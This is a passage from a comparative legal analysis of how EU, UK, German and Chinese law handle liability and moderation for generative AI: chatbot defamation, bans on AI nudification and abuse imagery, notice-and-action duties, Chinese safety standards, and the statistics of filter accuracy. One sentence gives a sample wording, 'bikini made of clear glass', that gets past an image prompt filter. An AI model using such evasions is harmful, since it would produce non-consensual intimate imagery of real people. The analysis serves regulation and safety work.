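According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the ruling was significant because the Munich court treated Google as a direct interferer. German law had treated search engines as "indirect interferers", liable only after notice of a clear infringement. But the court left open whether the duty to check an overview might begin only with a complaint, because the publishers had already complained to Google. The ruling was also preliminary, and it is unclear whether Google appealed, according to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated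 Summaries*.

Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of Google's control over such text. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court found that Google did not steer the answers' content and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

The rulings differ partly because the courts faced different legal questions. The Berlin case concerned trade mark infringement, which requires a company to use the mark in its own commercial communication, and the court relied on EU case law about online marketplaces. The facts also differed. The Berlin answers summarised comparisons from other websites, while the Munich overviews contained invented claims. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the two cases and concludes that the exemptions apply only to a limited extent, if at all, once a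 court regards an output as the provider's own statement. But the courts still disagree about whether running the algorithm amounts to controlling its output, which is very important in deciding whether the provider is neutral.

Vetrugno sees a convergence towards liability, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as well. The Berlin ruling makes that harder to accept. The Frankfurt court also accepted liability only in principle, and dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. An appeal in the Hamm case could let Germany's Federal Court of Justice clarify the law. None of these German decisions settles how the exemptions apply across the EU.

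#### Should generated text have an exemption?

Bassini and Palumbo propose what Verfassungsblog calls a "stick-and-carrot" approach. Generative AI providers would accept the Digital Services Act's risk and transparency duties and in return receive the liability protection of a host. They would not be strictly liable for the output of systems that nobody can fully explain. Smaller companies would benefit most, because they could not easily survive many lawsuits.

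Notice and takedown works poorly for private chatbot answers. A host acts when somebody reports illegal content, but a person may never learn what a chatbot told a stranger about them. Even if they do, deleting the stored answer won't solve the problem, because the model writes a new one each time someone asks. The provider would have to stop the model from repeating the claim, which is a much larger task than taking down a post.

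Under current law, the chatbot's provider probably has no liability exemption for the private answer, and national defamation law decides whether it owes the builder anything. Once the user posts the screenshot, she is responsible for the post, and the social network can rely on Article 6 until it learns that the post is illegal. Her post does not give the chatbot's provider an exemption. A court may still order an exempt service to end or prevent an infringement.

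### AI and bot content in Britain

Who used the tool matters more under British law. Section 55 of the Online Safety Act counts content as user-generated even when a user produces it with software or an automated tool. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the user must apply the tool but need not control it. A shop that uses another company's chatbot to answer customers on its social media page is therefore probably still producing user-generated content.

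Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) extends the category of user content to the output of chatbots that users create for others. It also confirms that the Online Safety Act treats any AI content users share exactly like content made by a person.

The result changes if the service itself runs the chatbot. Taylor Wessing argues that this output is not user-generated, while the safety duties of user-to-user services cover only user-generated content. A social network might therefore have to consider its own chatbot in a risk assessment but have no duty to act against a particular answer. The rules on search are broader because they define search results as content that a search engine presents in response to a request, whether or not a third party wrote it. A chatbot's answer could therefore fall under the search duties even though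 it is not user content.

The Act also leaves unclear when a bot's output is illegal. Content is illegal under the Act only if it amounts to a criminal offence, and many offences require intent or knowledge. Section 59(12) confirms that content from a bot can amount to an offence, but does not specify whose state of mind counts. Taylor Wessing suggests that intent may be easier to infer behind a bot that follows fixed rules than behind a less predictable AI model. If nobody had the required intent, the duties on illegal content do not apply, even if the content is harmful.

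The chatbot's answer about the builder becomes user-generated content only when the person who asked for it posts it where other users can see it. Even then, the Act's illegal content duties do not normally require the network to remove it, because defamation in the UK is a civil wrong, not a crime. The post could be criminal if she knew the claim was false and intended it to cause serious distress, but not if she believed the chatbot.

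The builder would therefore have to rely mainly on defamation law. In England and Wales, website operators have a statutory defence for statements they did not post. The social network could use this defence much more easily than the company whose chatbot wrote the sentence.

### The provider as producer in China

China's Interim Measures make it largely unnecessary to decide who provided the content, because Article 9 makes the provider of a generative AI service responsible as a producer of online information content. That category comes from 2019 rules that set separate duties for content producers and the platforms that carry their content. A chatbot company is therefore treated much like someone who writes an article, even though a user's prompt led to the text. Users remain responsible for their own conduct, and providers must act against those who use the service for illegal activities.

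Article 4 requires providers and users to respect other people's reputations, so the false answer about the builder can be a breach before anyone shares it. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. Further training suits a chatbot better than removal alone because it can make the model less likely to repeat the claim to other users.

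When the user posts the answer, she becomes the producer of her post and the social network has a platform's duties, but the chatbot's provider keeps its own responsibility. But Article 9 does not guarantee the builder compensation. Under China's Civil Code, a claim for damage to reputation generally depends on fault, so he may still have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care.

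## What must be prevented, and at which stage

A law can cover an image generator but require little filtering. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without her clothes. If the provider only has to act when told, it can wait for a complaint. If it has to reduce risk, it must make such pictures less likely across the service, but it can choose how, and a single such picture does not prove a breach. If it has to prevent them, it must have safeguards in place before the request arrives to stop the picture from reaching the user. Even then, the law seldom requires perfection, and legislators usually soften the duty with words such as "proportionate" or "reasonable".

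The Digital Services Act mostly requires providers to act when told, and also requires designated services to reduce risks. The AI Act requires prevention of two narrow kinds of content. British law combines all three duties of acting when told, reducing risks and preventing content. The Chinese rules require prevention from the choice of training data onwards.

### Notice and action under the Digital Services Act

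Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to give people an easy electronic way to report content they consider illegal. A proper notice includes an explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact location (usually a web address), a statement of good faith and, except in child abuse cases, the sender's name and email address. The provider must decide on the notice promptly and carefully and tell the sender the result.

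A notice can lead a provider to lose its liability exemption as a host, but it does not itself oblige the provider to remove anything. If a careful provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the notice gives it knowledge of the content, and the provider must then act quickly to keep the exemption. A notice about a sexual image of a child would normally meet this test. A notice claiming that a chatbot invented a builder's fraud conviction might not, because the provider cannot tell from the text whether the conviction is real.

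The procedure suits content that users share, such as a custom chatbot in a public store, because this content, unlike a private answer, has a web address and is visible to other people. Article 16 applies only to hosting services, so if ChatGPT hosts users' prompts and uploads but not its own answers, someone who objects to an answer has no right to use the procedure.

Even for published images, notice and action has serious limits. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. It linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to such material. Only eight of them, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online. Another 22 were named on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. Many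 of the other results were leftover search records, some for content that may never have existed.

Shultz and colleagues conclude that the Act applies too late, relies on victims to find and report the images, and reserves its strongest duties for the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small and often foreign sites. The Act also sets no deadline for removal, while new British and American rules require it within 48 hours. A deadline would shorten the time a fake picture stays online but would do little about gateway pages, which offer visitors the means to make new ones.

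Designated services must also reduce the systemic risks they identify, including the spread of illegal content. ChatGPT's provider will have this duty once the transition period after its designation ends. The Act suggests better moderation as one measure, but the provider can choose others, such as changing the design of the service.

### Article 8 and voluntary filtering

Article 8 prevents EU and national authorities from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. It does not restrict monitoring that providers choose to do, so OpenAI can check every prompt against its own usage rules without breaching it.

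Article 7 makes that choice less risky, because a host does not lose its liability exemption merely by filtering in good faith. But if the filter finds a specific illegal file, the host has knowledge of that file and must deal with it.

Article 8 rules out only general monitoring obligations, so courts can still order a service to look for specific content. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), decided under an earlier law with the same rule, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an order requiring a social network to filter all its users' files for copyright infringements. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), it allowed a national court to order the removal of posts identical or equivalent to one already found defamatory, as long as Facebook did not have to make its own legal assessment of each post. By the same reasoning, a court could probably order an image service to block re-uploads of a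 particular fake nude, but not to inspect every upload for anything unlawful.

It is less clear whether Article 8 protects a provider from having to check its model's answers. A company writing its own text is probably not acting as an intermediary, so a duty to check that text would fall outside the article. Legislators could then require output filters, though the article would still limit how far they could require input filters. But a provider could argue that the article covers all information an intermediary stores, including both the prompts and the answers in a chat history.

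A duty to reduce risk can also push a provider to filter. If a designated service keeps finding illegal material and nothing else reduces it, filtering may be the only realistic option. Recital 30 of the Act rules out general monitoring duties in practice as well as in law, so the provider could cite it against a regulator that leaves it no alternative. But large providers already filter voluntarily, so they are more likely to argue with the Commission about how well their filters work than about whether to filter.

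### The AI Act's ban on intimate and abuse images

The AI Act contains no general duty to filter output, so a provider does not breach it merely because its chatbot defames someone or helps write a fraudulent email. Some of its rules affect moderation indirectly. Article 5 bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age, disability or social situation, in ways that distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a companion chatbot that pressures lonely users into spending their savings, but it depends on the system's effect on the user, not on the type of content. Providers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models promise safeguards against output that copies protected works.

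Two new bans in Article 5 go further. The European Union added them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and they have applied since 2 December 2026. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, supported a ban on sexual deepfakes because the Digital Services Act mainly deals with their spread on platforms.

The first, in point (ba), covers AI systems that create or alter images, video, audio or "similar material" if the result is realistic and depicts the intimate parts of a person who can be identified, or depicts such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban applies only if the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that generation or manipulation. Posing for nude photographs therefore does not count as consent to new ones made by AI.

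Point (bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive. That definition includes realistic images of children who do not exist, so nobody has to be identifiable, and consent is irrelevant. The only exception is where a "without right" defence applies under national law, which can protect police work and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. A provider can hardly show that its filters stop abuse images unless someone tries to produce them, but testers' protection from prosecution varies by country.

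Recital 12 of the amending regulation explains the scope of the ban on adult material. Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, bare buttocks and female breasts. An image is "realistic" if the person looks believable, even if the scene is implausible, so a believable nude on the surface of Mars would count. The table applies these rules to requests about the colleague, who has not consented to any of them.

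| Request | Within the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove her clothes in an office photograph | Yes | The result realistically exposes intimate parts |
| Put her face on an invented naked body | Yes | The body need not match her real one |
| Imitate her voice in a sexual recording | Yes, if listeners could identify her | Audio counts |
| Put her in a swimsuit | Usually not | Intimate parts stay covered, though a very small swimsuit could expose the buttocks |
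| Draw her naked as an obvious cartoon | No | The picture is not realistic |
| Brighten a nude photograph that already exists | No | The edit does not expose more or change a sexual act |
| Write a sexual story about her | Probably not | The wording covers images, video, audio and "similar material", and text is hard to fit in |

Some of the permitted outputs could still humiliate the person depicted, and data protection or national law may forbid them. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted a mandatory consent request for depictions of real people, but under the final law, only systems intended to generate intimate material are expected to have a way to collect and prove consent.

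#### When the ban applies to a general-purpose generator

A provider breaches the ban by placing a system on the market or putting it into service in either of two situations. In the simpler one, the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. Under the Act's definition, intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). An app that advertises "undress anyone" falls into this category even if it also edits holiday pictures.

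A general-purpose generator has a different purpose, so the second situation matters more for companies such as OpenAI. The ban applies if all of the following are true:

1. The system's design, training, abilities or user interface make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. A user can get that outcome without "significant technical modification" of the system.
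3. The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

Almost any capable image generator without safeguards would meet the first two conditions, since users will predictably ask for nudes and the model can probably make them. The third condition will therefore decide most cases. The ability to generate such material is not itself a breach, and recital 12 expressly allows providers to develop that ability. A one-off result should not be a breach either, because the outcome must be reproducible.

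In recital 12, the EU also gives examples of safeguards that correspond closely to the stages of a moderation system. Providers can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, check prompts and outputs, restrict usage, detect abuse and set up a procedure for reports. These measures are optional, but a provider that relied only on reports would struggle to show that it reliably prevents anything.

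According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. That is more lenient than "reliably prevent" in Article 5, which is the binding text. Neither sets an acceptable failure rate. Under the recital, providers should also plan for foreseeable ways around their safeguards. If users discover that "bikini made of clear glass" gets past a prompt filter, the provider cannot simply blame them for misleading wording and has to correct the problem once it notices it or receives a report.

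Article 5 does not exempt open-source systems, but it is hard to say what counts as a significant technical modification of one. Anyone can download small add-on files that change what an open image model produces, and attaching one takes little skill. A provider could call this a modification that it did not make and cannot prevent. A regulator could reply that a change thousands of people make in a few minutes is neither significant nor hard to foresee. Recital 12 helps the provider somewhat, because corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system. The ban refers to AI systems, so developers who publish only a model, without an interface, may dispute whether it applies to them. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of such downloadable models as well as gateway sites.

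The ban on use is narrower. It applies to deployers who use a system in order to make the forbidden material, so an advertising agency that gets a nude image by accident does not breach it. Private users are not deployers, so the ban does not cover a man at home who makes a nude image from a colleague's photograph, even though the provider's safeguards should block requests like his. National criminal law may apply to him. A 2024 directive requires member states to make it a crime to create and then publish such images where this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply, and the directive does not require them to punish creation without publication.

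The bans probably conflict little with Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, which prohibits general monitoring obligations. The AI Act leaves that Act's liability chapter, including Article 8, unaffected. Checking every prompt for requests to undress people could look like general monitoring, but a provider can comply largely through training and output checks, which concern its own product. The bans also target two defined kinds of material rather than illegality in general. Checks on uploaded photographs are closer to general monitoring, since users provide the photographs.

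The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, as the Commission acknowledged when it published guidelines on the older prohibitions. On the day the bans began to apply, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps on their services. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, app stores are often the main way people reach these tools. Action by the stores could make an illegal app much harder to find, even when its maker is outside Europe and ignores the AI Act.

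### Prevention in Britain

Section 10 of the Online Safety Act places all three kinds of duty on user-to-user services. They must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content. They must reduce the risk that people use the service to commit priority offences, which include terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud and sharing intimate images without consent. They must also swiftly take down any illegal content they learn about, priority or not. Search services have a somewhat weaker duty to minimise the risk that users encounter priority illegal content, or other illegal content the provider knows about.

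The duty to prevent covers what people encounter, not everything a model generates. If a user of a social network makes an abuse image with its built-in generator and keeps it private, no other user encounters it. But making the image is a priority offence, so the network arguably has to reduce the risk of people using its generator to make such images. Standalone image generators that fall outside the Act have neither duty.

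British law has no equivalent of Article 8, so Ofcom can recommend automated scanning much more freely than EU authorities can require it. However, Ofcom's codes may not recommend using proactive technology to analyse content that users communicate privately. A code can therefore recommend scanning a public gallery of AI pictures, but not private messages between the gallery's users.

#### The measures of May and November 2026

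In May 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, ahead of the rest of its new package. It also brought forward a measure on crisis response protocols, or plans for handling a sudden surge of harmful content. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put the intimate-image measures in place. The code changes took effect at the end of the month.

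Once a deepfake is circulating, hash matching can spare the victim from finding and reporting each copy. It will not stop the first copy, and it may miss a new picture made from the same photograph.

The November decisions address part of that problem, but only for child abuse. Certain services should use tools that detect previously unseen abuse images, which in practice means classifiers. Ofcom also decided to recommend that certain providers:

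- use hash matching for known abuse images on more services, including user-to-user pornography services
- use hash matching for terrorism content
- ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content
- apply sanctions to UK users who share or upload other illegal content
- keep illegal content out of children's recommendation feeds
- strengthen protection against grooming, with highly effective age checks if they do not protect every account in the same way.

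Where the recommendation applies, its use of the word "generate" means a provider should ban a user who makes an abuse image with its tools, even if the user never posts it. The sanctions for other illegal content apply only to sharing and uploading, so they would not clearly cover someone who privately generates terrorist propaganda.

None of the November measures is in force yet, because Parliament still has time to object. Murray presented them as amendments to four existing codes and a new code for proactive technologies. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) makes the measures sound more binding than they are, since a provider may use others that work equally well. For known abuse images, however, it is hard to think of an alternative as effective as hash matching.

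The final measures are narrower than Ofcom's 2025 proposals, which also included automated detection of grooming, fraud and illegal suicide content. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on proactive technology for a broader range of harms. These harms are technically harder to detect than abuse images because much depends on context. For example, a message saying "don't tell your parents" may come from a groomer or from a relative planning a surprise party.

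#### Offences aimed at image generators

Criminal law covers some of the tools that the Online Safety Act does not. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, and the maximum sentence is five years. The offence covers anything made or adapted for creating such images, including a program or a data file. A model specially trained on abuse images therefore counts even if it has no interface and nobody offers it as a service. The Act also targets tools designed to make fake intimate images of adults without consent. Its offences apply only from their commencement dates, which can be later than the date the Act became law.

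These offences cover tools designed or adapted to create abuse images, which excludes an ordinary image generator with weak filters, even if some users create such images with it. The EU ban can apply to that same generator because it lacks safeguards. Britain has strong criminal penalties for specialised tools, but a gap remains for careless providers of general ones until the planned regulations on AI services are in place.

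British law is stricter than the AI Act towards individual users. Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A person can commit this offence without showing the image to anyone, though the police will often not find out about images made on a private computer.

### The Chinese standard, step by step

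The Interim Measures require providers to keep unlawful content out of their services, and the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 explains how to do this at each stage. CSET's translation uses "shall" for most of the steps, although the standard is voluntary.

#### The list of risks

The standard's requirements depend on a list of 31 risks in five groups. An appendix on assessment methods suggests a minimum number of blocked keywords for each risk in the first two groups.

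| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harm to the national image | At least 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health | At least 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Unauthorised use of a person's likeness, defamation, invasion of privacy | No minimum |
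| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in areas such as medical information | No minimum |

The list includes serious crimes, political speech that would be lawful in Europe, and wrongs that European law mostly leaves to private lawsuits. The fake nude of the colleague would fall under pornography, use of her likeness and privacy, and the invented fraud conviction under defamation. A Chinese provider has to consider both in advance, even if neither victim has complained.

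#### Training data and the model

Prevention starts before the provider collects any data. The provider randomly samples each proposed source and estimates how much of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers the 29 risks in the first four groups. If the share is above 5%, the provider must not collect from that source. After collecting data, it takes another sample and applies the same limit. For example, if 51 of 1,000 pages sampled from a forum contain such content, the provider must leave out the whole forum, including the other 949 pages.

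A source that passes can still contain a lot of bad material, so the provider must also filter all training data with keywords, classifiers or manual checks. The 5% limit is an early test of a source and does not permit the provider to train on the bad 5%. How the provider defines a source could affect the result, because the term can mean a single website, a data supplier or an entire open-source dataset. A website that would fail on its own might pass as a small part of a large, mostly clean dataset.

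People who label data then help teach the model what to avoid. The standard requires separate rules for safety labelling, and at least one reviewer must approve each safety example. No one may both label and review data in the same task. During training, the provider must treat safety as one of the main measures of the model's quality. It can do this by testing the model on questions likely to produce forbidden content, then training it further to correct its mistakes.

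The standard also sets a minimum qualified rate for the model's output before any further processing, so a provider cannot meet it by putting a strict output filter on a badly trained model. The EU ban on intimate images gives providers more freedom, since the test is whether their safeguards work together.

#### Keywords and user suspensions

Once the service is running, the provider must use keywords, classifiers or other tools to check what users type. The appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500, so the provider chooses most of the keywords. Frequent updates matter because users invent new spellings and code words, and a harmless name can suddenly become politically sensitive. Keywords are less useful for the third and fourth groups of risks. For example, the words in a request to edit a photograph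 don't show whether the person in it has agreed to the edit.

Providers must also announce a rule for suspending users who enter illegal or unhealthy information many times in a row, or who reach a certain total in one day. The standard lets each provider set both numbers. A user can therefore lose access for what they typed in a private chat, even if the model refused every request. The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to suspend users, but only those who frequently provide clearly illegal content, and only after a warning.

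The provider needs enough monitoring staff for the size of its service. These staff follow changes in national policy and analyse complaints from outside, and the provider uses their findings to improve the output. This helps explain how Chinese chatbots can change their answers on a news event soon after official policy changes.

#### Models on a user's device

The standard also covers models that run on a phone or another device, where the provider cannot monitor every conversation. Users must activate the service through an official channel. A security module on the device must check generated content with keyword libraries or similar tools and keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. The device receives new keywords and security settings when it goes online.

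These rules are one way to moderate software that runs outside the provider's servers. They work for a phone maker that controls the device and its updates, but would work poorly for an open model that a user downloads and runs without the security module. That user has no official activation and no reason to install a keyword filter. The logs also reduce privacy, since running a model locally no longer guarantees that records of its use stay on the device.

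#### When prevention fails

If illegal content still appears, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the provider to stop it, correct the cause and report to the authorities. A draft from April 2023 would have given providers three months to retrain a model so that it did not generate the content again. The final Measures mention further training but drop the deadline, perhaps because nobody can guarantee that a model will never repeat a particular mistake. If someone uses the service for illegal activities, the provider must act, for example by warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or closing the account. It must also keep records and report the case.

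Regulators proposed more direct intervention in their December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. If a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. Only blocking the chatbot's next answer would not satisfy this rule, because the user would still be in danger.

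## How accurate moderation has to be

Every automated filter makes mistakes, so a duty to prevent illegal content raises the question of how many are acceptable. China's recommended standard sets pass rates in percentages. British rules mostly describe good performance in words and leave providers or Ofcom to decide what meets the description. The EU's Digital Services Act sets no required level, but providers must publish how often their tools make mistakes. It also matters a lot which mistakes a rule counts, because illegal content is rare and some common measures of accuracy are misleading for rare content.

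### One filter, one million outputs

Suppose an image generator produces a million pictures in a week, and 100 of them are illegal. Its output filter has a recall of 99%, so it catches 99 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 lawful pictures, which adds 9,999 false positives. Only about 1% of the 10,098 flagged pictures are illegal.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99 of 100 illegal pictures flagged | 99% |
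| False positive rate | 9,999 of 999,900 lawful pictures flagged | 1% |
| Accuracy | 990,000 of 1,000,000 pictures sorted correctly | 99% |
| Precision | 99 of 10,098 flagged pictures illegal | About 1% |

All four figures are correct, but a provider trying to impress a regulator would leave out the last one. Accuracy in the statistical sense is the least useful of the four. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate here, because it would be wrong only about the 100 illegal pictures.

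The precision is low because illegal pictures are rare. If a tester gave the same filter 100 illegal and 100 lawful pictures, it would flag 99 illegal ones and one lawful one, and its precision would be 99%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the provider also states what share of the test material was illegal. The developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%, without losing any recall, for half of the flags in the real service to be correct.

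The provider could instead make the filter less sensitive. If the filter then caught 80 illegal pictures and flagged only 0.1% of the lawful ones, it would flag about 1,080 pictures, 7% of them illegal. But it would let through 20 illegal pictures instead of one.

Checking the flagged pictures again would also help. At 30 seconds each, a human reviewer would need about 84 hours to look at all 10,098. A second classifier that was equally good, and made its mistakes independently of the first filter, would leave about 98 illegal pictures and 100 lawful ones flagged. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

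The harm from a false positive depends on what the provider does next. Someone whose birthday picture gets blocked can usually reword the request. If the provider automatically closed accounts or reported users to the police, nearly 10,000 mistakes a week would be indefensible.

### The Chinese pass rates

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to contain none of its 31 listed risks (the "qualified rate"). An appendix describes how to test this and adds other pass marks, shown in the table as translated by CSET.

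| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, by hand | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of listed risks |
| Model's answers, with keywords, classifiers or similar tools | At least 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
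| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Filtered training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, with technical tools | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% rate is in the main text of the standard. The other pass marks are only in the appendix, which the standard labels as reference material. A model that misses any of the four pass marks for its answers fails this part of the assessment.

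#### Before any filter

A pass rate of 90% allows one test answer in ten to contain forbidden material, but the share that reaches users should be lower. The pass rate applies to raw output, and an output filter can still stop many of the bad answers. The test questions also cover the 31 risks, so they should be more likely than ordinary requests to produce forbidden material.

OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 show how much results depend on whether images are checked before or after filtering. Before filtering, 78% of images made in instant mode and 93% of those made in thinking mode followed OpenAI's rules, so only thinking mode would pass a 90% threshold for raw output. After filtering, about 99% of outcomes were safe in both modes. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used its own rules and prompts, but it shows that a Chinese provider can fail even if its users would hardly ever see a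 forbidden picture.

The qualified rate does not measure the accuracy of the filters that check what users type, and the standard sets no minimum recall or precision for them. A provider could therefore pass with a well-trained model and a poor keyword filter that blocks thousands of harmless prompts.

#### Refusing too little and too much

The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others. The questions to refuse cover the 17 risks in the standard's groups on "socialist core values" and discrimination, with at least 20 questions for each risk.

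The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The 5% limit on refusing them discourages cautious developers from making the model refuse everything on several of these subjects. Without the limit, a model that refused every question would pass the refusal test and probably have a very high qualified rate too, since refusals seldom contain anything forbidden. The European laws set no comparable numerical limit on refusals.

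Specialised models are an exception. The developer of a medical chatbot may leave history out of the questions the chatbot should answer, but must then include it among those it should refuse. A harmless question about a Ming emperor could then count as one to refuse.

#### What 1,000 questions can show

A test on a random sample only estimates a model's true pass rate. If the true rate is p and the sample contains n questions, the result will fall within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the true rate 95% of the time. For a rate of 90% and 1,000 questions, this margin is 1.9 percentage points, so a model that passes on 900 questions probably has a true rate between 88% and 92%. For the refusal tests, with 300 questions and a pass mark of 95% or 5%, the margin is 2.5 points.

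The pass marks make no allowance for this uncertainty, so a model passes with 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 and fails with 899. A model with a true acceptable-answer rate of 89% has about one chance in six of passing the manual check. The description of the test sets no limit on repeat attempts, and four fresh samples would give that model roughly an even chance of passing at least once. To be almost certain of passing with one sample, a provider needs a true rate of about 92%.

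These calculations assume an unlimited supply of questions. If the bank has only the minimum 2,000, a sample of 1,000 covers half of it, and the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points. For a sample of 300 from a bank of 500, it is about 1.6 points. But these smaller margins apply only to the average for the bank sampled, not to the questions people will ask the chatbot.

A model can also score well on average while failing completely on one subject. The bank needs at least 50 questions on terrorism and extremism, so a sample of 1,000 questions from a 2,000-question bank might include only about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and nothing else would score 97.5%. It could fail every question on four subjects of that size and still score 90%.

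#### Who writes the questions

The provider builds the question banks itself. For the main bank, the standard recommends at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, and the provider can decide which risks the remaining 870 cover. The bank must include every language and type of output that the service offers, and the provider must update it at least once a month.

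Such a question bank is useful for comparing versions of a model. If last month's model passed 96% of the questions and this month's passes 91%, something has probably gone wrong. But the bank does not show how often users receive forbidden content, because few users ask questions like these, and those who want such content may ask in ways the test writers did not think of.

The provider also has an interest in passing. It can word the test questions in ways its model handles well and still cover every risk. The risky questions it uses in training can be the same as the test questions. A model trained on its own test may do well on those exact questions and badly on slightly different ones.

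The automated check has a similar weakness, because providers commonly use classifiers both to filter the training data and to grade the answers. If a classifier misses a new slang term for a drug, it can let the term into the training data and later pass an answer that uses it. A person may notice the term, which is a good reason for the standard to require a manual check as well. The authorities' tests before launch are an even better safeguard, because the provider does not choose the questions.

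### Ofcom's "appropriate balance"

Britain's draft criteria for proactive technology contained no pass rate. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article by the lawyer Graham Smith, quotes the version on which Ofcom consulted in June 2025. It recommended that a provider configure a tool so that it "strikes an appropriate balance between precision and recall". The provider would have to consider:

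- the risk of the harm on its service, and how common the illegal content is there
- the proportion of detected content that is a false positive
- how well its other systems identify false positives
- for child abuse images and grooming, the importance of not sending false reports to the National Crime Agency or a foreign agency.

Suppose that the image generator that produces a million pictures is part of a social network, and the illegal pictures show child abuse. The more sensitive setting misses only one of them, which matters a great deal for such a serious crime. If trained staff check every flagged picture before anyone reports a user, the provider has a good case for accepting nearly 10,000 false positives. Without such staff, it should probably choose the less sensitive setting or stop sending automatic reports. Ofcom's draft guidance allowed a provider either to aim for high recall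 and add further checks, or to choose higher precision to protect users.

The draft treated a flag only as a reason to suspect illegal content. The provider would then review the item under its normal moderation rules. People would have to check an "appropriate proportion" of the flagged items, starting with those most likely to be mistakes. Providers with less accurate tools would have to put more effort into review. Smith infers that another automated system could check the rest of the flagged items. Ofcom's code on illegal content already recommends that providers set and record their own targets for the accuracy of moderation decisions.

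A provider could also have concluded that no available tool was good enough if it could not reduce a high rate of false positives. The draft did not specify what rate was too high. Ofcom accepted that the effect on free expression could therefore differ significantly between services, and Smith objects that users could not predict what a provider would block.

In November 2026, Ofcom adopted only the part of this plan on previously unseen abuse images. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommends tools "capable of detecting" them, a phrase that sets no minimum recall.

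Compared with the Chinese pass rates, Ofcom's approach makes it easier to treat harms differently. A single percentage cannot reflect that missing an abuse image is much worse than missing an advertisement for counterfeit shoes. But Ofcom's approach also makes it harder for a provider to know in advance whether it has done enough, and for Ofcom to prove that it has not.

### Tools that Ofcom can order services to use

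A provider can choose measures other than those in the codes of practice, but Ofcom can require it to use a particular tool by issuing a technology notice. Ofcom can issue these notices to user-to-user and search services to deal with terrorism content communicated publicly, or with child sexual exploitation and abuse content. Notices about child abuse content can also cover private communications, whereas the codes cannot recommend proactive technology for those. Ofcom can also order a provider to make its best efforts to develop or find a suitable tool against child abuse content.

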